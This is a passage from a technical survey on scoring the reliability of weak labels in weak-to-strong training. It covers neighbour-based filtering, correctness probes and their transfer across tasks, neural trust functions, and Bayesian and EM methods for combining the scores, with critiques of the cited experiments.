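| Trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels | 99% | 0.98 |

The result in the last row cannot be obtained in weak supervision, because it requires the true labels. But the table shows that the representation matters a great deal and a good pretrained model can be useful even when many neighbourhoods are mixed.

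Language tasks can be harder because a representation may group texts by topic rather than by answer. Two questions about photosynthesis may be close together even though the answer to one is true and the answer to the other is false. If the answers to neighbouring questions are unrelated and the labels are balanced, right and wrong labels will both have an average agreement of 0.5 with their neighbours.

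One remedy is to use a representation that already reflects the task. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on true sentiment labels from a different dataset and used it to select weak labels for IMDB film reviews. An ordinary BERT student trained on the selected labels reached 87.2%, compared with 81.9% when ordinary BERT selected the labels and 78.3% without selection. A developer without related labelled data can still choose a model pretrained on text from the same domain. For biomedical abstracts, selecting with BioBERT instead of BERT raised the student's F1 score from 59.6 to 61.1.

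The strong model's representation should usually be better than the weak supervisor's for finding similar examples. Suppose a supervisor labels "not bad at all" as negative. Its own representation probably puts that review near other reviews containing "bad", where a negative label looks normal. If the strong model's representation captures the phrase's meaning, it puts the review among positive ones, where the negative label stands out.

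The research group EleutherAI found that representations from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B worked slightly better than those from early or late layers for predicting an example's answer from its neighbours. Representations from a student that has already trained on the weak labels are riskier to use, because they may have begun to group examples by the supervisor's mistakes.

The two usual distances are Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which ignores vector length. They pick the same neighbours if the developer first scales every vector to the same length. Otherwise they can pick different neighbours, and *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) notes that SimiFeat is sensitive to the choice of distance.

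A larger k averages out random errors but brings in less similar examples. Zhu and colleagues analyse this trade-off by treating an example's own label as one more vote. With 40% random errors, a strict majority is right 54% of the time when k is 5 and 83% of the time when k is 20, provided all the neighbours have the same true label. If this condition holds for 80% of examples at k = 5, it must still hold for at least 53% at k = 20 for Zhu and colleagues' lower bound on the vote's accuracy to improve. They used k = 10.

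In the 2022 study, Lang and colleagues used K = 20 and found that the exact number mattered little. With RoBERTa on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, student accuracy was 76.9% at K = 5 and 72.2% at K = 80, compared with about 67% without selection. A developer should still keep K below the size of the smallest group of examples that belong together. If a pool has only 12 questions on some topic, setting K to 50 gives each of them at least 39 neighbours from other topics.

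### When neighbours can correct a label

A student can sometimes correct wrong labels because it treats similar examples alike. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, state when this can happen, using a condition called expansion. They take all the examples with one true answer and divide them into those with correct weak labels and those with wrong ones. Let U be a set of correctly labelled examples that some possible student answers correctly. Expansion with constant c requires that, for every such U above a minimum size:

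share of wrongly labelled examples with a neighbour in U > c × share of correctly labelled examples in U

If a student answers U correctly and gives neighbours the same answer, it also answers U's wrongly labelled neighbours correctly. To reproduce those wrong labels, it would have to make mistakes on correctly labelled examples too.

Let α be the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and whose disagreement with the weak labels is not too large, they prove that:

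student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 20% of them. With c = 0.9, the student's error is at most 13%, so it must have corrected some labels. With c = 0.5, the bound is 25%, which doesn't guarantee any improvement.

When errors are scattered, almost every wrong label has correctly labelled neighbours, so c can be high. When they are concentrated in a cluster, a student can repeat the supervisor's mistakes there and still answer everything else correctly. If few examples outside the cluster have neighbours inside it, c is close to zero. Analysing the cluster separately doesn't help, because α must be below 50% and 80% of the cluster's labels are wrong.

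Lang and colleagues measured expansion on IMDB reviews that a crude rule had labelled by counting the words "incredible" and "horrible". They used paraphrases as neighbours, and their student was a simple classifier trained on sentence embeddings. The table gives the student's highest error across five runs.

| True class | Expansion (c) | Wrong weak labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
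| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected labels where expansion was high but not where it was low. This result comes from only one dataset with two classes, and measuring c required true labels, so a developer can't run the same check on an unlabelled pool.

Expansion also doesn't guarantee that a vote among neighbours will be right, because a wrong label can have some correctly labelled neighbours and still be in the local majority. This is likely near the boundary between two classes, where supervisors make many of their mistakes. In the 2022 study, replacing suspicious labels with the majority label of their neighbours mostly didn't make the training labels more accurate. Dropping suspicious labels is safer, because a bad vote then removes a correct label but doesn't add a wrong one.

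### Filtering in weak-to-strong training

EleutherAI tested neighbour-based filtering in the weak-to-strong setup itself. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Llama 3 8B. Of 25 language datasets, 21 were informative, since supervisor and student both scored almost perfectly on the other four. The researchers took Llama's activations from layer 16 of 32, before any fine-tuning, and looked for weak labels that conflicted with them in three ways:

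- a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours
- a logistic regression trained to predict the weak labels from the activations
- TopoFilter, also with k = 50

Each time, they removed the 10% of labels with the strongest disagreement and fine-tuned the student on the rest. On seven datasets, TopoFilter removed more than 10% because keeping only the largest connected groups already discarded that many. All three filters did worse than ordinary training on all the weak labels. Changing k, the layer or the strength of the regression's penalty didn't clearly improve the underlying predictions.

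These results are good evidence against using this recipe with these two models. They are weaker evidence about how well the scores rank labels, because EleutherAI doesn't report how many of the removed labels were wrong. Suppose 20% of the labels in a pool are wrong, and a filter removes 10% of the pool. If half of the removed labels are wrong, the filter finds errors at two and a half times the rate of random removal, but it raises the share of correct labels only from 80% to 83%. If the correct labels it removes belong to hard questions, the student may lose more than it gains.

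The student may also have had little to gain from filtering, because it starts from the same activations as the filters and ordinary training may already make the corrections that a vote would suggest. EleutherAI similarly suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. Lang and colleagues considered the same possibility in 2022 but found that selection still helped when one model supplied both the representation and the student. However, they used true labels to help choose how much data to remove, and their weak labels came from keyword rules instead of a language model.

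EleutherAI also used the neighbours' vote directly to predict the answers to test questions. The vote occasionally beat the fine-tuned student but did badly on many datasets, which suggests that neighbouring examples in those datasets often had different true answers. A vote that predicts answers poorly may still flag some wrong labels, but measuring how many would require comparing the flagged labels with the true ones.

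### Combining neighbours with supervisor agreement

*DC-W2S* gives each reasoning step z two scores. Self-consensus, SC(z), is the supervisor agreement score described earlier, 1 minus the variance of the labellers' marks. Neighbourhood consensus, NC(z), averages SC over the 20 most similar steps:

NC(z) = (1/20) × Σ over neighbours z′ of SC(z′)

NC differs from ordinary neighbour agreement because it never compares z's label with its neighbours' labels. Suppose the labellers all mark a step incorrect but all mark its 20 neighbours correct. Both scores are still 1, the highest possible value. NC can therefore detect regions where the labellers disagree, but not a label that conflicts with its neighbours' labels.

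A cutoff on each score divides the steps into four groups:

- P1: high self-consensus and high neighbourhood consensus
- P2: high self-consensus only
- P3: high neighbourhood consensus only
- P4: neither

Each question is whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another. Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, with over 4.2 million steps in total. The labellers were Qwen3-32B, with three prompts, and smaller Qwen3 models that continued the reasoning from each step eight times. All of them relied on true final answers. The prompts for Qwen3-32B included the answer, and the smaller models' marks depended on how many of their continuations reached it. The steps had no true labels, but true final answers provide much stronger supervision than a developer has when nobody knows the answers.

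The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to score steps, using labels from only some of the groups. They then used its scores to choose the best of eight chains for each test question. The table gives F1 scores for the chosen answers on a type of cell absent from training and on KEGG, a separate task about how genetic variants lead to disease. For KEGG, they found the neighbours using gene representations based on either cell images or protein sequences.

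| Step labels used | New cell type | KEGG, cell images | KEGG, protein sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 only | 63.4 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| P2 only | 60.6 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| P3 only | 57.5 | 86.3 | 89.5 |
| P4 only | 52.4 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| P1 and P2 | 64.2 | 90.2 | 84.7 |
| P1 and P3 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| P1 and P4 | 64.2 | 90.1 | 90.2 |

On the new cell type, training on groups with higher reliability scores gave better results, and P1 alone nearly matched the 64.0 from training on every label. But P1 contains about 62% of the step labels, so its advantage over the other groups may come partly from more training data. Adding P4, the group rated least reliable, to P1 helped about as much as adding P2.

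The order does not hold on KEGG, where P4 alone beat P1 alone by 3.4 points with neighbours based on protein sequences. KEGG has fewer than 300 test questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. *DC-W2S* suggests that P4 mixes wrong labels with correct labels on hard steps. Experts could test this by marking a sample of steps from each group, which would also show how accurate the labels in P1 are.

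## Training a correctness predictor on other labelled tasks

A developer who has no true labels for one task (the target) may have some for a related task (the source), such as published exams with answer keys. They can run the weak supervisor on the source, mark its answers right or wrong, and train a second model to predict those marks. This correctness predictor then scores the weak labels on the target. It can learn to detect mistakes that the supervisor makes confidently and consistently, as long as the source contains mistakes of the same kind. It does no better than guessing when the target is too unlike the source.

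### Neural trust functions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train their neural trust functions in these steps:

1. The supervisor answers every source question, and the developer marks each answer right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0).
2. For each answer, the developer saves h, the vector of activations in the supervisor's last layer at the last token of its answer.
3. A small network f learns to turn h into a score t = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(h))) by minimizing the average of −[z ln t + (1 − z) ln(1 − t)].
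4. The supervisor answers the target questions, and the same network scores those answers without any further training.

The last token is a good place to read the activations because the supervisor computes them from everything before it, including the question and any written reasoning. The supervisor already computes these activations when it writes the label, so the main extra work is running it on the source tasks.

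If 70% of the source answers with a certain kind of activation are right, the loss in step 3 is lowest when t is 0.7 for those answers. The score therefore estimates reliability on the source. Target answers with the same kind of activation may have a different accuracy.

| Source | Target | Supervisor | AUROC | ECE | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Five multiple-choice benchmarks | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
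| MATH | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | MATH | Gemma 3 1B | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Chess puzzles | Other chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The chess result does not test transfer, because both sets of puzzles came from the same collection. For the Gemma predictor, the paper's description of the experiment gives GSM8K and MATH, but one table lists MATH and Omni-MATH.

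Purity differs much more than AUROC between the two mathematics rows. Purity depends on the supervisor's accuracy and on how many labels the developer keeps, which was 500 out of about 7,500 for Gemma and 416 out of 2,749 for Qwen. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers kept as many labels as the supervisor got right, up to 2,000. They needed the true labels to set that number, so a developer without true labels might choose a worse number.

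Among the 416 olympiad labels the predictor rated highest, 80% of those on the easiest problems were right, but only 10 of the 51 on the two hardest levels were. With the larger supervisors Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, about 44% of the selected labels on those two levels were right. A predictor trained on easier problems can therefore give high scores to wrong answers on hard ones, and a developer who checks only overall purity will not notice.

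### Why some scores are almost perfect

The average AUROC of 0.92 for multiple-choice questions hides a wide spread. The table gives results for each target with two supervisors.

| Target | AUROC, Qwen3-0.6B | AUROC, OLMo 2 1B | Purity, Qwen3-0.6B | Purity, OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
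| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.980 | 0.920 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.761 | 0.689 | 0.905 | 0.755 |

Qwen3-0.6B answered 39% of OpenBookQA's test questions correctly. The activations of such a weak model probably don't contain enough information to identify, with near-perfect accuracy, which of its answers to new questions are right.

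The questions may not have been new to the predictor. Its training data came from what Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the MMLU training set, which had about 100,000 questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, note that MMLU's official auxiliary training set contains questions from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, also used questions from an earlier collection to fine-tune models for comparison.

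The targets were the training questions of the five benchmarks. If the source data also included the ARC and OpenBookQA questions, the predictor had seen the same activations with their correctness labels and could have memorized them. AUROCs are much lower on SciQ and SocialIQA, which are not among the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues name.

Overlap between the source and the test benchmarks seems a more likely explanation for the near-perfect values than the size of the source, which is how Uzunoğlu and colleagues explain the high average. Predictors trained on each benchmark's own questions, typically 1,000 to 10,000 of them, did have a lower average AUROC of 0.82. But a larger source should also have helped on SciQ and SocialIQA, where the MMLU predictor averaged 0.81 for Qwen3-0.6B. Removing every shared question from the source and retraining the predictor would show which explanation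 is right. Until then, the range from 0.69 to 0.85 is a safer guide to what a developer can expect on a new multiple-choice benchmark.

A predictor with an AUROC of only 0.69 can still be useful for selecting labels. OLMo 2 1B answered 39% of SocialIQA's test questions correctly, but 75.5% of the labels the predictor selected were correct. The predictor's scores were less useful as probabilities, with an ECE of 0.107 and a Brier score of 0.229. That is barely better than the Brier score of about 0.24 from giving every label a score of 0.39.

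### Layers, tokens and the number of source labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested their design choices on 1,000 chess puzzles, with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor. Each row after the first shows the standard predictor with one change.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard: layer 28 (the last), last answer token, 50,000 source labels | 0.956 |
| Layer 13 | 0.928 |
| Layer 1 | 0.765 |
| Last token of the question | 0.744 |
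| Average over all answer tokens | 0.770 |
| 10,000 source labels | 0.890 |
| 1,000 source labels | 0.842 |
| 100 source labels | 0.759 |

At the last token of the question, the supervisor has not yet written its move, so the predictor must rely mostly on how hard the puzzle looks. AUROC is much higher at the last answer token, which suggests that the standard predictor detects more than difficulty.

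The predictor also doesn't need all 1,024 activations. In another test on chess, the researchers compressed them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.87 with 16 directions and 0.93 with 256, compared with 0.91 with the full vector. A developer with few source labels could try this, since a smaller input makes it harder for the network to memorize the training examples.

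All these tests used puzzles from the same collection as the source, so they don't show which layer or token transfers best to a different task. A developer with several labelled tasks should compare layers by training on one task and testing on another.

On multiple-choice questions, scoring all the answer options instead of only the chosen one took about four times as much compute and brought no consistent improvement. Having the supervisor write a short explanation before answering didn't consistently help either.

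### How well correctness probes transfer

Neural trust functions build on earlier work with probes. Most correctness probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and turn it into a probability. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and answers whose activations lie further along it get higher scores.

A probe transfers only if right and wrong answers differ along roughly the same direction in both tasks. Suppose one activation is high for right trivia answers and another is high for right arithmetic answers. A probe trained on trivia then gives the second activation almost no weight. If the first activation is unrelated to correctness in arithmetic, the probe's AUROC there will be about 0.5.

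Several studies have found that a probe trained on one task can fail on others. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA beat both the model's evaluation of its own answers and its output probabilities by nearly 20 percentage points on held-out TruthfulQA questions. On eight other datasets, the probe's average accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing and about 10 points below self-evaluation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions learned from seven datasets were largely at right angles to one another, and that training on a mixture of tasks didn't solve the problem.

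A probe can also appear to transfer between tasks because it picks up the model's ordinary confidence. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset usually had an AUROC above 0.5 on others, but much of this performance could be matched using the output probabilities. The paper concludes that models have separate signals of correctness for different skills rather than a universal one.

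Transfer works better when the source and target need similar skills. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a chain of reasoning would reach the right answer. On OlympiadBench, a probe trained on GSM8K's much easier grade-school problems did almost as well as one trained on OlympiadBench. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K was slightly worse, but still beat every baseline.

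*No Answer Needed* (2025) tested probes that read a model's activations before it answers. Probes trained on TriviaQA transferred to several other datasets better than the baselines did, but they could not predict success on GSM8K. The chess predictor of Uzunoğlu and colleagues also failed on multiple-choice questions (AUROC 0.56), but that test changed both the subject and the answer format, so either change could have caused the failure.

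The evidence on using more varied sources is mixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer, contrary to the result with seven datasets. The paper also found that probes transferred much worse when the task required a few more steps of computation, even within the same subject. A developer should therefore choose sources that match the target in difficulty as well as subject.

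How well a correctness predictor transfers also depends on the supervisor. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. For a Llama model, the probes were 18.9 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome on their own dataset, and 15.2 points more accurate on the others. For Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse than this baseline on average. Good transfer with one supervisor is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work with another.

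### Predicting what the strong student knows

A developer can also train a predictor of whether the strong student's answers are correct. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-14B to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022. Lang and colleagues trained the predictor on ARC science questions, each labelled with whether the model answered it correctly. The table compares this predictor's AUROC with that of predictors trained on each target's own labels.

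| Target | Trained on the target | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reading comprehension) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| WinoGrande | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The predictor transferred well to other science questions but did slightly worse than chance on GSM8K, where the trivia probes also failed. Training on GSM8K's own labels gave an AUROC of only 0.69, so correctness on GSM8K was hard to predict even without a change of task.

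P(IK) is a score for the student's answer. On a yes-or-no question, the developer can convert it into a rough score for the weak label:

reliability = P(IK) if the weak label matches the student's answer, and 1 − P(IK) if it doesn't

With a P(IK) of 0.9, a label that matches the student's answer scores 0.9 and one that conflicts with it scores 0.1. This scoring ignores the evidence from the supervisor's answer. If the supervisor is usually right when it disagrees with the student, the conflicting label should score higher than 0.1.

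Lang and colleagues used P(IK) to choose between the two models. When it was above 0.8, they trained the student on its own answer. Otherwise they used the weak label, after blending it with the labels on similar examples:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels in the batch

The blend changes the labels only slightly. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the new label is at least 0.72, no matter how strongly the similar examples point to "no". The choice of model can flip a label only when the supervisor was nearly undecided or P(IK) was high.

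The next table gives the student's accuracy with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. In the middle row, the student learned to predict P(IK) from ARC's true labels, but the scores did not affect which labels it trained on.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Weak labels and P(IK) training, no selection | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

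On SciQ and BoolQ, most of the gain came without any selection. True labels from a source task can evidently help a student directly, so crediting the whole improvement to the reliability scores overrates them. In a fair comparison, the student gets the same source labels with and without selection.

### Signs that transfer has failed

A predictor can have a low ECE without transferring successfully, as the chess predictor did on multiple-choice questions. The developer should therefore plot the scores to check that they vary.

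Simple rules are a useful baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that two kinds of probe did worse than a length-based rule in all 20 runs. A developer should compare the predictor with answer length and the supervisor's ordinary confidence on labelled tasks. If the predictor ranks labels no better than these simpler scores, training it on the source labels gave no benefit.

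With several labelled tasks, the developer can test transfer by leaving out one task at a time, training on the rest and measuring AUROC on the omitted task. This test is most informative when the omitted task differs from the others in the way the real target does. If the target is harder than any source task, for example, the developer can train on the easier tasks and test on the hardest. The developer must first remove any questions that the training tasks share with the omitted task, or the predictor may appear to transfer when it has only memorized answers.

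The most direct check is to have experts label a random sample of the target. If half of 100 sampled weak labels are right and the predictor's AUROC is 0.75, its standard error is about 0.05, which is small enough to rule out guessing. Measuring purity in the top-scoring part of the pool takes a larger sample. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 labelled chess puzzles to look for a cutoff that would keep the share of wrong labels below 10%. For n sampled labels above a cutoff, they computed an upper limit on that share:

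upper limit = observed share wrong + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

Here δ, set to 0.1, is the accepted chance that the true share of wrong labels exceeds the limit. The cutoff of 0.895 kept about 474 of the sampled labels, so the second term was 0.049 and at most 5.1% of those labels were allowed to be wrong. The same cutoff kept 16.1% of the remaining pool, and fewer than 10% of those labels were wrong.

The formula applies to a cutoff chosen in advance, but they had tried up to 3,000 cutoffs. Correcting for that many attempts raises the second term to 0.104, so the limit would exceed 10% even if all 474 labels were right. A developer can avoid the correction by choosing the cutoff on one half of the sample and computing the limit on the other, though this makes n smaller. If experts cannot judge even a sample of the target, none of this is possible, and the developer must rely on trial runs with tasks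 that people can still check.

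## Combining several scores into one estimate

These scores often conflict for the same label. Bayes' rule can combine them into one probability if the developer knows how often each score value occurs with right and wrong labels, and how strongly the scores depend on one another. Without true labels, the developer has to assume both, so a cruder rule is often safer.

### Bayes' rule on odds

The odds that a label is right are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

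new odds = old odds × P(evidence | label right) / P(evidence | label wrong)

Suppose 75% of a supervisor's yes-or-no labels are right. A developer has counted how often three signals appear on a similar task with true labels.

| Signal | Right labels | Wrong labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's confidence is above 0.9 | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Supervisor gives the same answer to every rewording | 70% | 35% | 2 |
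| Strong model, before fine-tuning, picks the same answer | 80% | 20% | 4 |

A label with all three signals has odds of 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48, or a probability of 0.98. If the strong model picks the other answer, its ratio is 20/80, or 1/4. The odds are then 3 × 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 3, and the probability is back at 0.75.

A calibrated confidence score already includes the supervisor's average accuracy. If that score is 0.85, the developer should start from odds of 0.85/0.15 = 5.7 and not multiply by 3 again.

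### Double counting

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent given whether the label is right. Maximum probability, margin and entropy are not independent on yes-or-no questions, where they rank labels identically. A developer who counts all three multiplies the odds by 8 instead of 2. If the strong model disagrees with the label, the odds come to 3 × 8 × 1/4 = 6, a probability of 0.86. Counting only one of the three gives odds of 1.5, a probability of 0.60.

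*Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (Rennie, Shih and colleagues, 2003) describes the same mistake in sorting documents by city. A classifier that treats words as independent counts each mention of "San Francisco" twice, once for each word, so it can assign a document to San Francisco when the document mentions Boston five times and San Francisco only three. Repetition can even make noise look like evidence, as it did with the five identical sources in Ratner and colleagues' example.

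Confidence and consistency are less obviously the same signal, but they often fail on the same labels. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated mistakes that a model repeated in all 15 additional samples from mistakes that varied. The table shows how well several scores distinguished each kind of mistake from correct answers, measured by AUROC, for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

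| Score | Varying mistakes | Repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| That probe and one on Qwen2.5-14B's activations | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated mistakes, because the researchers selected them for having no variation. The drops in token probability and P(True) are more informative, because they show that the supervisor's confidence also tends to be misleading where repeated samples are.

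A second model adds evidence that is closer to independent. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. A second model can help without being better than the first. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, probes on two 3-billion-parameter models each had an AUROC of about 0.81, slightly below the 0.825 of a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. Adding the small Qwen model raised the AUROC to 0.836, and adding the small Llama model raised it to 0.845. However, Tan and colleagues used true labels to train these probes and choose their weights.

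A developer can also discount signals that overlap. For m signals with correlation ρ:

ln(combined ratio) = Σ ln(ratio of each signal) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The divisor is the one in Kohli's formula for effective votes. The result is exact when the signals are equally informative and normally distributed, and their correlation is the same among right labels as among wrong ones. It is approximate for yes-or-no signals like those in the example. Three signals with ratios of 2 and a correlation of 0.6 have a combined ratio of 2.6 instead of 8. With this ratio and the strong model's disagreement, the label's probability is 0.66.

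Measuring ρ properly requires true labels. The correlation across the whole pool is usually too high because useful signals all rise with correctness, and using it makes the estimate too cautious. A developer with true labels can skip the formula and fit the combination to those labels. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) does this by training a calibrated classifier on the model's verbalized confidence, its internal score for its answer, and agreement across samples.

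### Rules without fitted weights

When there are no true labels, equal weights are a reasonable default. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found them "quite robust" for predicting outcomes such as students' grades. According to Daniel Kahneman's summary of that work, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (2013), each predictor needs some validity and the predictors must first be on comparable scales. Converting them to ranks or standard scores (the number of standard deviations from the mean) puts them on comparable scales. The table applies both methods to five invented weak labels.

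| Label | Confidence | Matching samples of 10 | Strong model's probability for the label | Average rank (5 is best) | Sum of standard scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 10 | 0.10 | 3.67 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.97 | 9 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.87 |
| C | 0.96 | 6 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.95 | 8 | 0.60 | 2.33 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.60 | 7 | 0.70 | 2.00 | −2.41 |

Average ranks ignore the gaps between values, so D and E end up close together although their confidence differs greatly. This helps when a score's values mean little or a few extreme ones would dominate a sum. Standardized sums are better when the gaps are informative, as they may be for the strong model's logit margins.

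Both rules can still count the same evidence twice. Here two of the three signals come from the supervisor, so label A ranks well even though the strong model strongly disagrees with it. If the developer first averages the supervisor's two standard scores and then adds the strong model's, A's total falls to −0.83 and A drops below C and D.

The third option is to keep a label only when two signals agree. Requiring at least eight matching samples and a strong-model probability above 0.5 keeps B and D. This suits a large pool in which keeping wrong labels does more harm than losing correct ones, but it doesn't rank the labels it keeps. Purity also falls if the two signals tend to be wrong on the same labels, as it does with two supervisors that share errors.

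Wen and colleagues' AI agents used a softer version of this rule. They compared each weak label with the prediction of a probe that uses a direction found in the strong model's activations without labels. If the two agreed, the agents weighted the example by the higher of the two confidences. If not, they weighted it by a small fraction of the lower one.

Scores can also be multiplied. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a measure of the model's uncertainty about an answer, such as its negative log-probability, by the answer's average dissimilarity to other samples. The product performed better than the uncertainty measure alone in 26 of 27 combinations of measure, model and type of task. It also performed better than the sum of the two numbers, but the paper's additive version did not standardize them first, so the comparison is little evidence about standardized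 sums. A weakness of the product for weak labels is that if every sample gives the same answer, the dissimilarity is 0 and so is the product, even when the supervisor gave that answer a low probability.

None of these rules produces a probability. The developer can convert a combined score s into one with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs))) and choose a so that the average probability matches the supervisor's estimated accuracy. But many values of b fit that average equally well, from b = 0, which gives every label the same probability, to large values that push nearly all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Choosing b requires some examples with ground-truth labels, so without them it is safer to use the score only for ranking.

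### The EM posterior method

Wen and colleagues' agents also developed a method that does estimate probabilities without true labels. They called it EM posterior, after expectation-maximization, and used it on questions about which of two chatbot replies, A or B, is better. It works in six steps:

1. The strong base model compares the replies before any fine-tuning. The margin is log p(A) − log p(B). With three prompt templates and both orders of the replies, each example gets six margins, which reduces the effect of wording and position.
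2. The average margin gives a prior probability π that A is better.
3. Each example gets four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, the standard deviation of the margins, and whether the margins favour the supervisor's answer.
4. An error model uses these features to estimate t, the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and f, the chance that it picks A when B is better. Each is a logistic function of the features. The fit chooses the functions that make the observed weak labels most probable, given that P(supervisor picks A) = tπ + f(1 − π).
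5. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the weak label. If the supervisor picked A, the odds that A is better are π/(1 − π) × t/f. If it picked B, they are π/(1 − π) × (1 − t)/(1 − f). A temperature adjustment then softens the uncertain probabilities.
6. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions replace the base model's as input to the error model, and the method recomputes the labels. It does this twice.

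Suppose π is 0.60, t is 0.85 and f is 0.25. If the supervisor picked A, the odds for A are 1.5 × 3.4 = 5.1, so the label's reliability score is 0.84. If it picked B, the odds for A are 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the label B scores 0.77. If π were 0.95 instead, the label B would score only 0.21, and the student would train mostly towards A. If t equals f, the supervisor's choice carries no information and the probability of A stays at π.

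Earlier methods also used a model's predictions in place of the true labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) trains a classifier on crowd workers' labels, then estimates each worker's errors by comparing the classifier's predictions with that worker's answers, even if each example has only one label. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) presents this procedure as an algorithm that starts from the average of the workers' labels. EM posterior instead starts from a model pretrained without the weak labels, and it uses error rates that vary between examples.

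The agents' version risks double counting the weak label in two ways. First, the fourth feature depends on the label that the error model has to predict. Combined with the sign of the average margin, it reveals which reply the supervisor picked, so a flexible error model could reproduce every weak label without learning anything about its accuracy. The agents' simple logistic functions limit this, but leaving the feature out would be safer. Second, the retraining rounds use predictions from a student that has already trained on the same examples, so part of the weak label's influence is counted again as new evidence. Cross-fitted predictions would reduce this problem.

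### Why the prior must be informative

The weak labels show how often the supervisor picks A, but not how often it is right. If π is 0.5 for every example, the fit cannot distinguish a supervisor with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 from one that guesses or one that is nearly always wrong, because all three pick A half the time.

An informative prior can determine the supervisor's error rates. Suppose A is better in 90% of one group of examples and 10% of another, and the supervisor picks A in 74% of the first group and 26% of the second. If its error rates are the same in both groups, it must pick A 80% of the time when A is better (t = 0.8) and 20% of the time when A is worse (f = 0.2).

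The prior must also be calibrated. If A is better in 70% of one group and 30% of the other, the same supervisor picks A in 62% and 38% of cases, respectively. A developer who still assumes 90% and 10% will estimate t at 0.65 and f at 0.35. The method then underestimates the supervisor's accuracy and relies too heavily on the overconfident strong model. When both models make the same mistakes, the method instead overestimates the supervisor's accuracy.

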